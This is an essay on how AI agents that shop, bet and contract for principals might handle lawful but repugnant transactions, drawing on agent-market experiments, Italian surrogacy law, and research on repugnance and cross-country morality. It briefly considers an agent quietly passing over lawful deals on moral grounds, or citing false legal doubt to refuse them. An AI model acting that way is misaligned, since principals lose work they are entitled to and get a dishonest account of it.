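# How AI agents should handle legal transactions that some cultures find repugnant

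## AI agents that buy, bet and sign contracts, and which laws bind them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts for a person or firm, called its principal. It can search for goods, haggle with a seller, place a bet or accept the terms of a contract. Most of what principals want is ordinary shopping, but some of it is legal where it happens and still offends many people, there or in other countries, such as paying a woman to carry a pregnancy or betting on when somebody will die. Economists call an exchange repugnant when the parties want it and some third parties disapprove of it and want to prevent it. A human broker who gets such a request can go ahead, raise the matter with the client, or decline. An AI agent has the same options, and someone has to decide which one it should take.

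### From instruction to payment

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows a delegated purchase from start to finish, on a small scale. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a classified-ads market for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each participant's answers went into a separate system prompt (the standing instructions that a model works from) for their agent. Every agent had $100 to spend.

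The agents then traded without going back to their principals for approval. The market ran on Slack, the office messaging platform, where a program gave agents turns at random. On its turn, an agent could post an item, make an offer on someone else's item or close a deal. In one run, a seller's agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55, and they closed at $65. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents struck 186 deals for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met to swap the goods, and Anthropic gave each of them a gift card worth $100 plus their sales minus their purchases.

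One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, because nobody had told it about the first one. The mistake was minor, but an interview that doesn't bring up a snowboard will also miss most of a person's moral limits unless it includes questions about them.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for study, and in two of them some participants had a weaker model without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). A principal who doesn't notice losing a few dollars probably wouldn't notice an agent quietly passing over a deal on moral grounds either. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

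### Agents that bet

Prediction markets offer agents a wider range of things to trade. The unit of trade is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a "Yes" costs $0.60. If the event happens, the holder receives $1 and has gained $0.40. If it does not, the holder has lost $0.60. A buyer who puts the probability at *p* therefore expects to gain

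*p* × 0.40 − (1 − *p*) × 0.60 = *p* − 0.60

dollars per contract, and the purchase makes sense only for someone who thinks the event more than 60% likely. This is why traders read the price as a probability. A "No" on the same event costs about $0.40. Fees move the threshold a little. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, a simulator that replays records from the US exchange Kalshi, charge a buyer who accepts an existing offer 7% × price × (1 − price). At $0.60 that is about 1.7 cents, so the buyer needs a probability of nearly 62%.

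A holder can also sell before the event. On Kalshi, a holder sells a "Yes" by buying a "No", and the exchange then cancels the pair and releases $1. If the holder bought "Yes" at $0.60 and its price has risen to $0.75, the holder buys "No" at $0.25, has spent $0.85 in all, and makes $0.15 before fees.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, with instructions to maximize profit. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices, the rules for settling each contract and the state of its account. It could search the web and keep notes before buying, selling or waiting. Software stopped it from putting more than 15% of the account into one market, and the rules of the experiment barred humans from overriding individual trades. The six agents made 2,916 trades in total,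 and each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money.

Developers have since released stronger models, and the losses matter less here than who chose the bets. On Kalshi, the researchers chose them by drawing up a list of 29 series of contracts on subjects such as the weather, stock indices and award shows. On Polymarket, a second prediction market where the same models also traded real money, an agent could search the whole platform. The filters that Zhang and colleagues describe there screen for liquidity, trading volume and price movement, but not for subject. An agent that is told to maximize profit and can search the full catalogue therefore chooses what its principal bets on.

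Ordinary investors can now also delegate bets to AI agents. In September 2026, the New York investing app Public announced that its users could have agents trade event contracts through a partnership with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026).

### Who is involved

In the Public arrangement, the user is the principal. Public is the deploying business, which offers the agent to customers and decides what it can see and do. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and set its basic rules of behaviour. Kalshi is the venue, and the counterparty is whoever takes the other side of the trade. Everyone else is a third party, whether or not the trade affects them materially. One firm can hold several of these roles. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic was both developer and deploying business.

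The business that deploys an agent can influence how it trades through the design of the system between user and model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of cryptocurrency agents that their own company ran. In the first, users put real money behind 3,505 agents for 21 days. They steered the agents with five sliders (for trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) and could add a written strategy. When the two conflicted, the sliders prevailed. In the second, the written strategy routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents opened 46.5% of their positions in assets that appeared on a short leaderboard in their prompt, about five times the rate expected by chance. The company had designed both the rule for conflicts and the leaderboard.

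None of the five sliders lets a user specify what they would refuse to profit from. A user could write that into the strategy text, but how closely the agent follows the text depends on how the company designed it.

### Lawful for whom?

A transaction can involve five or six parties who live or do business in as many places, and it may be legal in some of those places and illegal in others.

Two people who send an agent to the same venue for the same event contract can be in different legal positions because of where they are. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, supervises Kalshi, but some states hold that their own laws also apply. Connecticut sent cease-and-desist letters and subpoenas over prediction markets in September 2026, according to Gouker (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are On The Agenda At Democratic Governors Association Meeting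 Today*. The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) describes Kalshi and Polymarket as dodging state regulation. The customer's location also matters at the federal level. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, relayed a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation of Polymarket over access for US users.

An agent can often find out where a customer is, but some laws, such as Italy's on surrogacy, depend on who the customer is and apply wherever they go. In surrogacy, a woman agrees to bear a child and hand over parental rights to others, the intending parents. Since 2004 Italian law has punished anyone who carries out, organizes or advertises it. The penalty is three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million, according to the translation in Università Cattolica's *Surrogacy as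 a universal crime*. Italians who wanted a surrogate went abroad. Radiocor's *Europa*, a survey of European rules and prices, puts the cost at $100,000 to $200,000 in the United States and $45,000 to $80,000 in Georgia and Armenia.

Parliament closed that route in 2024. The amendment, Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica all’articolo 12 della legge 19 febbraio 2004, n. 40* (2024), adds one sentence to the old ban so that Italian law also punishes Italian citizens who commit the banned surrogacy acts abroad. The Senate passed it on October 16, 2024. The president signed it on November 4, after what observers cited by the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) called "an unusually long time", and it took effect on December 3 as Law 169. Politicians and newspapers loosely call the result a "universal crime", but the new sentence applies only to Italian citizens and doesn't cover the trade in eggs, sperm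 and embryos, which the older ban prohibits inside Italy.

Suppose a couple asks an AI agent to compare surrogacy clinics in a US state that allows paid surrogacy, and to sign with the best one. If the couple are American, the contract can be lawful for everyone. If they are Italian, they may have committed a crime under Italian law, even though the clinic and the surrogate have done nothing wrong under their own. The clinic, the price and the wording of the request could be the same in both cases, so an agent that checked only the law where the clinic operates would miss the Italian couple's possible crime.

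The word "organizes" also makes it unclear whether a business in Italy could be liable for deploying such an agent, since organizing is what the agent does. The text does not mention software, and liability would presumably depend on what the business knew and where the organizing took place.

Parents also face legal consequences after the birth. Rouleau-Dick, Tesfaye and Conti (2025) point out in *Italy's 2024 Universal Criminalisation of Surrogacy* that Italian officials, including those who register births, must report crimes they learn of in their work. Parents who come home with a child must therefore either reveal the surrogacy or hide it, and hiding it can be a separate offence. Since 2014, the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must offer some route to legal parenthood if the child has a genetic link to an intending parent and the arrangement was lawful where it took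 place. Italy could therefore prosecute a father and still have to recognise his legal relationship with his child.

The law appears to be in force as of early December 2026. No known ruling has struck it down, and no conviction under it seems to have become public. *Open Reflections Starting From the New Regulation on Surrogacy (Law No. 169/2024)* (Prosperi, 2026) defends it as fully compatible with the constitution and as protecting vulnerable women from economic exploitation. But the newspaper il manifesto argues that the law looks incompatible with the principles in recent Constitutional Court rulings, which put the child's best interests first.

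The latest decision from Italy's highest criminal court does not resolve this. NT+ Diritto's *Non può essere negato il differimento di pena alla madre sospettata* reported on December 4, 2026 that a woman facing a prison sentence had asked to postpone it as the mother of a child under three. The lower judges refused because they believed that a surrogate in Ukraine had borne the child. The high court annulled the refusal, holding that unproven surrogacy cannot cancel the rights that come with parenthood. The ruling concerned evidence and the interests of a child, and did not change Law 169.

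### The question

The discussion below concerns how an AI agent should handle a repugnant transaction that is lawful for every party (the principal, the counterparty, the venue, the deploying business and the developer) when the agent could lawfully do more than one thing. If a statute required the deploying business to serve the customer, or to turn the customer away, there would be little to discuss. Developers and deploying businesses may have fixed the agent's response in advance, and some developers publish rules for this. The question is then what those rules should be.

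The Italian couple's request falls outside the question because the law forbids it, and an agent can decline on that ground without judging whether surrogacy is wrong. It is unclear, however, whether a Connecticut resident can legally buy an event contract that the state contests. When legality is unclear, an agent needs more information about the law or the customer, which it can sometimes get. Asking about citizenship, for instance, would settle most of the surrogacy example. Moral disapproval doesn't help an agent determine whether a request is legal. It would also be dishonest for an agent to cite legal doubt when refusing a request that is plainly lawful and merely distasteful.

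The American couple's request falls within the category of legal transactions that some cultures find repugnant. Before the final vote on Italy's Law 169, members of the governing majority told the Senate that surrogacy abroad reduces a woman's body to a machine for reproduction. The law cannot be applied to the American couple, but the objection applies equally to their contract and to an Italian couple's.

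## What makes a transaction repugnant

The Italian politicians who condemned surrogacy abroad were objecting to contracts between other people. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth argued that such objections help determine which markets exist. He had repeatedly encountered them while helping to design markets and allocation systems. In Boston, children had priority at a school that an older sibling attended. Roth and colleagues proposed a system that would in effect have let two families swap those priorities when each preferred the other's school. Both families would have been better off, but Boston rejected the proposal because people felt that sibling priorities should not be traded.

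By the usual definition, a transaction is repugnant if the parties are willing but third parties disapprove and want to stop them. This definition comes from Leider and Roth's 2010 study of attitudes to kidney sales, which Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026) quote in *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*. It excludes exchanges in which one party acts under threat and exchanges that onlookers merely wouldn't make themselves. For example, someone who wants to close a boxing hall finds boxing repugnant in this sense, but someone who just dislikes boxing and stays at home doesn't.

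In *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, Roth narrowed the definition by adding that it is hard to identify any measurable harm to the objectors. Suppose a steel mill sells to a willing customer and poisons its neighbours' well. If the neighbours disapprove and want to stop the sale, the sale fits the 2010 wording but not the newer one. Few real cases are so clear. For example, residents who oppose a brothel may dislike both the idea of paying for sex and the traffic outside their houses. The wider 2010 definition suits an AI agent better, since an agent will rarely know which motives lie behind an objection.

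Neither version establishes whether the objectors are right. *Markets, repugnance, and externalities* (Krawiec, 2022) recounts the philosopher Michael Sandel's criticism that Roth accepts repugnance as a social fact and devises ways around it, without asking which instances are prejudice and which rest on serious moral reasons. Roth's approach may be enough for a market designer, but an agent that correctly recognizes a transaction as repugnant has learned only about public opinion, not whether the transaction is wrong.

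### Horsemeat, dwarf tossing and interest on loans

In 1998, Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption. Roth points out that the law sets no safety standards for meat. It isn't a cruelty law either, because it forbids killing a horse only if the killer knows, or should know, that people will eat it. When Roth wrote, pet food containing horse was apparently still legal. More than 4.6 million people had voted to stop others from eating horses, even though Europeans were importing American horsemeat to eat. Roth thinks the law targets restaurants because they are easier to regulate than family barbecues. If a Californian on holiday in Paris asks an agent to book a restaurant that serves horse steak, the meal is legal there, but most of those who voted in 1998 wanted to keep it off menus at home.

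Dwarf tossing is a bar entertainment in which customers pay to throw a person with dwarfism. In 1991, the French interior ministry called for a ban, citing the European Convention on Human Rights, and some towns imposed one. A man who earned his living by being thrown sued and won. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed the decision, ruling that the activity affronted human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that there was no work for dwarfs in France, and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France in 2002.

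If the officials had been worried about injuries, they could have required helmets and knee pads. Roth reads the rulings as treating dignity as a public good, which dwarf tossing diminishes for everyone. On that view, the man's consent could not make the activity acceptable, because the dignity at stake was not only his.

Roth compares dwarf tossing with wife carrying, a race in which men carry women over an obstacle course. Finland hosts a world championship, and the winner traditionally receives the woman's weight in beer. Roth uses the pair to show how hard repugnance is to predict. *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, suggests a reason for judging them differently: dwarf tossing turns a person into an object by making use of a physical vulnerability, and wife carrying doesn't. People can dispute that reason, but counting how many spectators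 each sport upsets would not have revealed it.

Charging interest on loans was once widely considered repugnant, and Roth recalls Max Weber's question of how an activity that was at best tolerated became a respectable calling. Most people now regard a mortgage as ordinary, although Islamic law, as commonly interpreted, still prohibits interest. If an agent is acting for a borrower who is an observant Muslim, the borrower may object to paying interest, and the agent should then treat that objection as part of its instructions.

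*The ethics of selling shares in your future income* notes that life insurance and trading in crop futures also went from being repugnant to being accepted. But some attitudes have hardened. Colonial American courts could sentence a bankrupt debtor to indentured servitude, and Europeans commonly paid for passage across the Atlantic by selling years of their labour. Almost everyone now finds indentured servitude and slavery abhorrent. So history gives no general reason to dismiss repugnance as a prejudice that people will outgrow.

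### How repugnance differs from illegality, disgust and harm

A haircut from an unlicensed barber may be illegal without anyone finding it repugnant. Paid sex can be legal even where both parties hide it from their families. The law can also be stricter than public opinion. The United States and western European countries forbid payment for kidneys. But when Hild and Schmidhäuser surveyed Americans and Europeans in late 2025, only 35% wanted society to prevent a sale between two people with comfortable incomes.

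Disgust is close to repugnance, and some writers treat them as the same. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Krawiec quotes, praised repugnance as "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". Other scholars dislike the word because it makes a reasoned objection sound like a gut reaction. Roth uses it for both. A person can oppose interest on loans without feeling disgust, and someone who is disgusted by the thought of kidney surgery may be very glad that surgeons perform it. Roth says that "unfair" or "unprofessional" would be a better word for some of these transactions.

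Claims of material harm differ from both because researchers can test them. Opponents of paying blood donors have argued that payment drives away volunteers and makes the supply less safe. Krawiec cites a study by Lacetera and colleagues in which gift cards for donors had neither effect. The researchers found no sign that volunteers stayed away or that staff had to turn down more donors. People who opposed payment only for those reasons should now be less opposed, but the study doesn't bear on the view that blood should be a gift.

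### Three thought experiments

People often object to the same transaction for several reasons at once. Changing one feature of it in imagination helps to separate them.

If nobody outside an exchange ever learns of it, it can't upset them or set them a bad example. Secrecy also removes much of the corruption objection, the claim that paying for a thing degrades it or changes how people value it. Krawiec cites the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who distinguishes corruption that depends on attitudes changing from corruption that is complete at the moment of purchase, even if the purchase stays secret. Only the second kind applies to a secret sale. The exploitation objection, that an exchange takes unfair advantage of somebody's poverty or weak position, still applies in full because secrecy doesn't make the terms fairer.

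Objectors also want to bar transactions they may never hear about, as Cardiff Garcia, who hosts The New Bazaar, observed. The Californian voters wanted to stop the sale of horse steaks, not just avoid hearing about it. Most purchases an agent makes are already close to secret, so any one of them will usually cause little distress and do little harm as a bad example.

Taking money out of a transaction removes objections to payment, such as the fear that a price turns a body into merchandise or that a large sum puts pressure on poor people. Kidney exchange comes close to a real test of whether that is enough to prevent repugnance. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. The surgeons do what they would do after a sale, and each donor gets something valuable in return, but nobody pays for a kidney. Roth wrote in 2007 that these swaps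 had not aroused repugnance. Krawiec describes a rougher start, in which the British Medical Association saw "commercial overtones" and another critic called the swaps a hidden form of organ sale. Removing payment evidently helped, but acceptance still took years of debate and, in several countries, changes to the law.

Removing money makes little difference to the case against horsemeat or dwarf tossing, because the voters objected to eating horses and the French court objected to the throwing itself. Removing the interest from a loan removes the whole objection, since lending without interest is a kindness. Sometimes people object only to the price. *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, a chapter on contested markets, distinguishes this from objecting to what is traded. After a hurricane, for example, many people accept a shop selling water at last week's price but condemn it for charging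 more.

The remaining change is to make the seller rich, which removes the part of the exploitation objection that depends on poverty. Hild and Schmidhäuser ran a similar experiment with 1,073 people in the United States and nine European countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a kidney sale and asked whether society should prevent it.

| Buyer's income | Seller's income | Would prevent the sale |
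|---|---|---|
| about $101,000 | about $101,000 | 35% |
| about $33,000 | about $33,000 | 37% |
| about $101,000 | about $33,000 | 45% |

The seller's low income made little difference when the buyer's income was just as low. Opposition rose when a richer person was buying from a poorer one. But even when both were financially comfortable, opposition was about four fifths of its highest level, so most of it had some other source. A seller earning $101,000 is not wealthy, though, and some respondents may have wondered why that person needed the money.

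A rich seller can also refuse more easily. *Repugnant Transactions*, by Erkut and Kübler, describes a laboratory experiment in which one person could pay another to take over an unpleasant experience. The researchers varied how unpleasant the experience was and whether the other person had a genuine right to refuse. Most participants rejected the transaction only when the experience was severe and the other person could not refuse. Neutral spectators judged much as the people receiving the offer did, while the people making the offer were more lenient. This difference largely disappeared when the other person had a right to refuse. An agent that adopts the point of view of the buyer it works for may therefore underrate objections that a bystander would see.

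We can apply all three changes to the American couple's surrogacy contract. The complaint that surrogacy reduces a woman's body to a machine would still apply if no one found out about the contract. If the surrogate is the wife's wealthy sister and takes no payment, worries about money and need disappear, and anyone who still objects is objecting to surrogacy itself. That group may be small, since between 21% and 26% of Hild and Schmidhäuser's respondents, depending on the incomes involved, wanted to prevent even a paid contract. An agent can satisfy people who reject surrogacy itself only by declining, but it can help address fears of exploitation, for example by choosing a clinic that gives surrogates their own lawyer.

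### What predicts repugnance

*What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?* (Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig, 2021) looked for patterns across 51 transactions, including the sale of kidneys, jury duty exemptions and permits to have children. In two online surveys in the United Kingdom, a total of 1,554 people rated how repugnant each transaction was and scored it on 21 other characteristics, such as whether it made them angry, affected the seller's dignity or harmed society.

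Many of these ratings rose and fell together. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that gathers correlated ratings into a smaller number of underlying dimensions, and arrived at five:

- moral outrage, which combines anger, disgust, a lack of empathy for the people involved and a belief that the transaction harms society;
- need for regulation, the extent to which people want rules for the transaction;
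- incommensurability, the sense that money can't express what the thing is worth;
- exploitation, the extent to which the transaction may take advantage of disadvantaged people;
- unknown risk, the extent to which sellers face dangers they don't know about or can't foresee.

Survey respondents disapproved most strongly of selling rights to hunt endangered animals, selling brides and selling votes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Ralph Hertwig, who directs a research centre there, concludes from the study that people may find two transactions equally repugnant for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Policy can protect vulnerable sellers if people fear exploitation, or reduce the risks and explain them clearly if people fear unknown risks. Respondents also found carbon emissions trading and permits to shoot rare animals highly repugnant, though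 both are legal in the United Kingdom.

*Who finds what repugnant and why?*, by the same researchers, reports which personal traits were associated with these judgments. Repugnance was stronger among people who regard some goods as sacred, consider religion important, hold conservative political views, or judge acts by duties and rules more than by results (deontological reasoning). It was weaker among people who value market efficiency. The pattern held in both samples.

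Moral outrage explains less than its first place on the list suggests, because anger, disgust and a belief in social harm are close to what it means to find something repugnant. Exploitation and unknown risk are more useful to an agent, because it can check both against the facts of a deal.

### Whether disapproval is itself a cost

Suppose those checks show that the seller is comfortable, well informed and free to refuse, and that nobody suffers material harm, but some people still disapprove. An agent that weighs harms and benefits then has to decide whether to count their disapproval.

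Let the buyer and seller gain $150 between them, and let 1,000 bystanders each be willing to pay $0.20 to stop the exchange. If the bystanders count, the total is

150 − (1,000 × 0.20) = 150 − 200 = −50

dollars, and the exchange should not happen, even though no bystander would give up a quarter to prevent it. With fewer than 750 bystanders, the total would be positive. With a million, a fiftieth of a cent each would be enough to block the exchange. The answer depends heavily on who counts as a bystander, and it isn't obvious whether Italian voters should count when an American couple hires an American surrogate.

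The number of objectors is also easy to overestimate. In Hild and Schmidhäuser's experiment, 33% of answers across six scenarios, including a harmless coin sale, favoured preventing the transaction, while respondents guessed on average that 44% would. If the figure of 1,000 were a guess inflated in the same proportion, the real number would be about 760, and the exchange would roughly break even. Roth also warns that interested parties sometimes stir up repugnance to win allies, and they would have more reason to do so if agents gave weight to it.

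An agent could make a larger error by misreading what the $0.20 would buy. Most people who disapprove of surrogacy object to the practice in general and have never heard of the particular contract. Suppose they would pay $0.20 each to end the practice for a year, and 50 such exchanges take place that year. The cost per exchange is then $4, and each exchange has a net gain of $146. An agent that charged the full $200 to every exchange would count the same disapproval 50 times.

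Better figures would not settle whether this kind of preference should count at all. Krawiec describes a long dispute over this among scholars of law and economics. Some would leave moral offence out of the calculation, while others insist on including every effect on third parties.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) uses the example of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that the US Post Office had banned from the mail in 1959. A prudish man and a lewd man rank three outcomes:

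| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudish man | nobody reads it | he reads it himself | the lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | the prudish man reads it | he reads it himself | nobody reads it |

The prudish man would rather suffer through the book than leave it to someone who might enjoy it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would prefer that the prudish man had to read it.

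Two principles seem hard to reject. The first is that each man should decide whether he reads the book. The prudish man would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than his reading it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his reading it is better than nobody doing so. The second principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Both men would rather have the prudish man read the book than have the lewd man read it, so that outcome is better.

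Together, these judgments form a cycle. The prudish man reading it is better than the lewd man reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the prudish man reading it. Whatever society chooses violates one of the two principles. Sen proved more generally that no rule for social choice can handle every possible set of preferences while respecting unanimity and even a minimal private sphere for two people.

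The circle disappears if each man cares only about his own reading. The lewd man then reads the book and the prudish man doesn't. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people coming to respect each other's personal choices, but he did not conclude that society should ignore the preferences people have about each other's lives. For an agent, the example shows that giving full weight to what people want for others can conflict with letting each person decide their own affairs, even when only two people are involved.

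One response is to let people bargain. The 1,000 bystanders could each contribute $0.18 and offer the buyer and seller $180 to call off the exchange, which would leave everybody better off than if it went ahead. In practice, each bystander would be tempted to let the others pay. And if such offers became common, people could propose repugnant deals just to collect the money.

### Dworkin's case against counting, and the reply

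Ronald Dworkin's argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) would exclude the bystanders' $200 from the sum. He distinguishes personal preferences, about what a person will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people will have or do. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some non-swimmers support the pool because they admire swimmers. Counting their support gives extra weight to the swimmers' own preferences, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting. It undermines utilitarianism's claim to treat people as equals, because what someone gets then depends on how much others respect their way of life.

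The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that each admirer has one preference, which is counted once. Hart seems right, but Dworkin's worry about equality doesn't depend on double counting. If a same-sex couple and a married man and woman seek identical surrogacy contracts, more bystanders may disapprove of the same-sex couple. An agent that counted disapproval would then have more reason to refuse the same-sex couple's contract, and might do so while arranging the other.

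Personal and external preferences are sometimes hard to separate. *A social-status rationale for repugnant market transactions* (Harless and Pancs, 2023) models an economy in which people hate having less of everything than somebody else. Norms against trading some goods for others can protect them by stopping the rich from buying their way ahead in every respect. If that is why people oppose kidney sales, their objection is partly about their own standing, and Dworkin's argument would not exclude it so easily. The model shows that this motive could produce repugnance but does not measure how often it does.

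A better argument for counting external preferences is that people care about many things beyond their own lives, and ignoring all of that would discard sympathy along with prejudice. Economists routinely count what people would pay to preserve a wilderness they will never visit. A bystander who would pay $0.20 out of concern for a surrogate's health also has an external preference. The legal scholar John Donohue, whom Krawiec quotes, adds that failing to understand the value of a social practice doesn't prove that it has none. Widespread disapproval may be a response to a harm that nobody has yet measured.

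The reply shows that an agent shouldn't ignore disapproval, but it doesn't justify adding up the bystanders' $0.20s. The surrogate's health matters however many people sympathize with her, and an agent can count it directly. Protecting a wilderness doesn't usually mean overruling two people about their own bodies or family. And if disapproval is evidence of hidden harm, the agent should look for that harm. If one of the 1,000 bystanders knows that the clinic conceals a medical risk from its surrogates, the agent should give that information more weight than the $199.80 the other 999 would pay.

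## How countries differ, and how well language models track the differences

An AI agent often has information about its principal's country, such as a billing address, before it has much other information about them. It could use the country to guess what the principal, or the people around them, would find repugnant. How useful the country is for this depends on how much opinion varies between countries and how accurately the agent's language model represents that variation.

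### Four countries, three transactions

In *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, Roth and Wang (2020) surveyed 2,225 people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about prostitution, surrogacy and global kidney exchange. In global kidney exchange, a patient and donor from a poor country swap kidneys with an incompatible patient and donor from a rich one, and the rich country's insurer pays for the poorer pair's surgery with the money it saves on dialysis. Nobody receives money for a kidney, but critics in Spain and elsewhere have compared the practice to organ trafficking.

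The researchers chose these countries because their laws are nearly opposite. At the time of writing, Germany and Spain allowed prostitution but not the other two, while the Philippines and the United States allowed the other two but banned prostitution, except in some rural counties of Nevada.

All three stories had the same characters. James and Erica live in the respondent's own country (for Filipino respondents, in the United States), and Maria is a married mother in the Philippines. In the surrogacy story, Erica is a model who doesn't want to interrupt her career with a pregnancy. She and James pay Maria, whose husband is out of work, a year's average Philippine income to carry their child. In the prostitution story, James is single, travels to the Philippines for work and regularly hires Maria for the same amount. In the kidney story, Maria's husband and James both need transplants,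 and the two couples exchange kidneys.

Respondents rated from 0 (definitely no) to 100 (definitely yes) whether the exchange used Maria and whether it was ethical. They then chose whether it should be legal and rated how strongly they held that view. In every country, at least three quarters wanted global kidney exchange to be legal. Smaller majorities wanted surrogacy to be legal. In an article for the Cato Institute, Mario Macis, an economist who reviewed the study for the journal, puts that support above 60% in all four countries. Most Germans wanted prostitution to be legal, most Americans and Filipinos did not, and Spain was too close to call.

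The average answers on whether each exchange was ethical followed a similar pattern:

| | Germany | Spain | Philippines | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | 45 (illegal) | 46 (illegal) | 55 (legal) | 62 (legal) |
| Prostitution | 47 (legal) | 38 (legal) | 35 (illegal) | 38 (illegal) |
| Global kidney exchange | 70 (illegal) | 60 (illegal) | 63 (legal) | 72 (legal) |

Opinion and law are somewhat correlated across countries. After adjusting for age, income, religion and other traits, Roth and Wang found that people were 19 percentage points more likely to support legal surrogacy if they lived where it was legal. The figure was 17 points for prostitution and 11 for kidney exchange. But four countries are too few to show why. For surrogacy and prostitution, the comparison is between Germany and Spain on one side and the Philippines and the United States on the other, and these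 pairs differ in many ways besides these laws.

Countries can also differ by 19 points and still have majorities on the same side. Germans are less supportive of surrogacy than Americans are, but most of the Germans in the survey would still permit it, though German law forbids it. An agent that inferred German opinion from the ban would be wrong about most of them. Similarly, Britain has banned payments to surrogates beyond their expenses since 1985, yet YouGov found that the British public would legalize such payments by 54% to 26%.

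Roth and Wang tested two explanations for the mismatch. The first was that the bans dated from a time when most people supported them. Younger respondents should then be more in favour of lifting them, but people under 35 answered much like older people. Opinion could still have shifted in all age groups at once. The second was that politicians gave way to a minority who felt very strongly about a ban. Opponents of surrogacy did not feel more strongly than supporters in any of the four countries, and in Germany supporters felt more strongly. Opponents of prostitution did feel more strongly in the Philippines, where 91% of those who wanted it illegal held that view strongly, against 75% of those who wanted it legal. Spain and the United States had similar gaps. Roth and Wang suspect that professional or religious groups shape these laws while most of the public pays little attention, though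 they did not test this.

People in the Philippines, where Maria lives, were the most likely to say that the exchange used her. Their average was 66 for surrogacy and 48 for the kidney swap, compared with 45 and 30 among Americans. Yet they supported legalizing both about as often as Americans did. Erkut and Kübler found a similar gap between the two sides of a deal in their laboratory. An agent that checked only public opinion in the buyer's country could miss a concern that is more common in the seller's.

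An agent also can't rank countries from permissive to strict and apply the ranking to every request, because people in a country may accept one transaction and object to another. Germans were the most accepting of prostitution in this survey and among the least accepting of surrogacy. In a Czech poll reported in Expats.cz's *Most Czechs back abortion, euthanasia; public divided on prostitution*, 81% supported legalizing euthanasia, but opinion on prostitution was split.

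Newer data on contested markets cover more countries but provide less information about each. Hild and Schmidhäuser's experiment covered ten countries but averaged only about 107 respondents in each. A percentage from a sample that size could be off by nearly ten points in either direction, which is as large as many of the differences between countries.

### People differ more than countries do

Two larger surveys cover moral questions in dozens of countries. In the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, people rated 19 acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 39 countries whether each of eight behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The closest items to a lawful but repugnant purchase are prostitution in the first survey and gambling in the second. Neither list includes surrogacy,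 kidney sales or bets on a death.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) puts answers from the World Values Survey and the Pew survey on a scale from −1 to +1. The World Values Survey average across countries and topics was −0.576, or about 2.9 on the original scale of 1 to 10. The Pew average was −0.244, meaning the share of "unacceptable" answers was about 24 percentage points higher than the share of "acceptable" ones.

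They also calculated how much countries differ from one another. For the World Values Survey, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 0.075, and its square root, the standard deviation, was 0.27. One unit on the new scale equals 4.5 points on the old one, so national averages are typically about 1.2 points from the world average on the old scale.

People within a country can differ much more than countries do. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used the survey's answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. The average for prostitution was 2.73, and their figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For homosexuality, the average was 3.38 and the standard deviation about 3.0. On prostitution, Singaporeans typically differ from their national average by twice as much as national averages differ from the world average.

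These figures give a rough idea of how much a country reveals about a person. Variances add up, so the share of all variation in opinion that lies between countries is

1.2² / (1.2² + 2.4²) = 1.44 / 7.20 = 0.20.

Someone who guesses a stranger's view of prostitution from the world average will typically be wrong by about 2.7 points (√7.2). Knowing the stranger's country reduces that error only slightly, to 2.4 points.

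The calculation assumes that people in other countries disagree with each other as much as Singaporeans do, and that countries differ over prostitution about as much as over the average topic. The country figures are also flawed, because Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers with zero before averaging, which lowers the score of any country where many people declined to answer. Better data might put the share at 15% or 30%, but country would have to matter several times as much to predict one person's view well.

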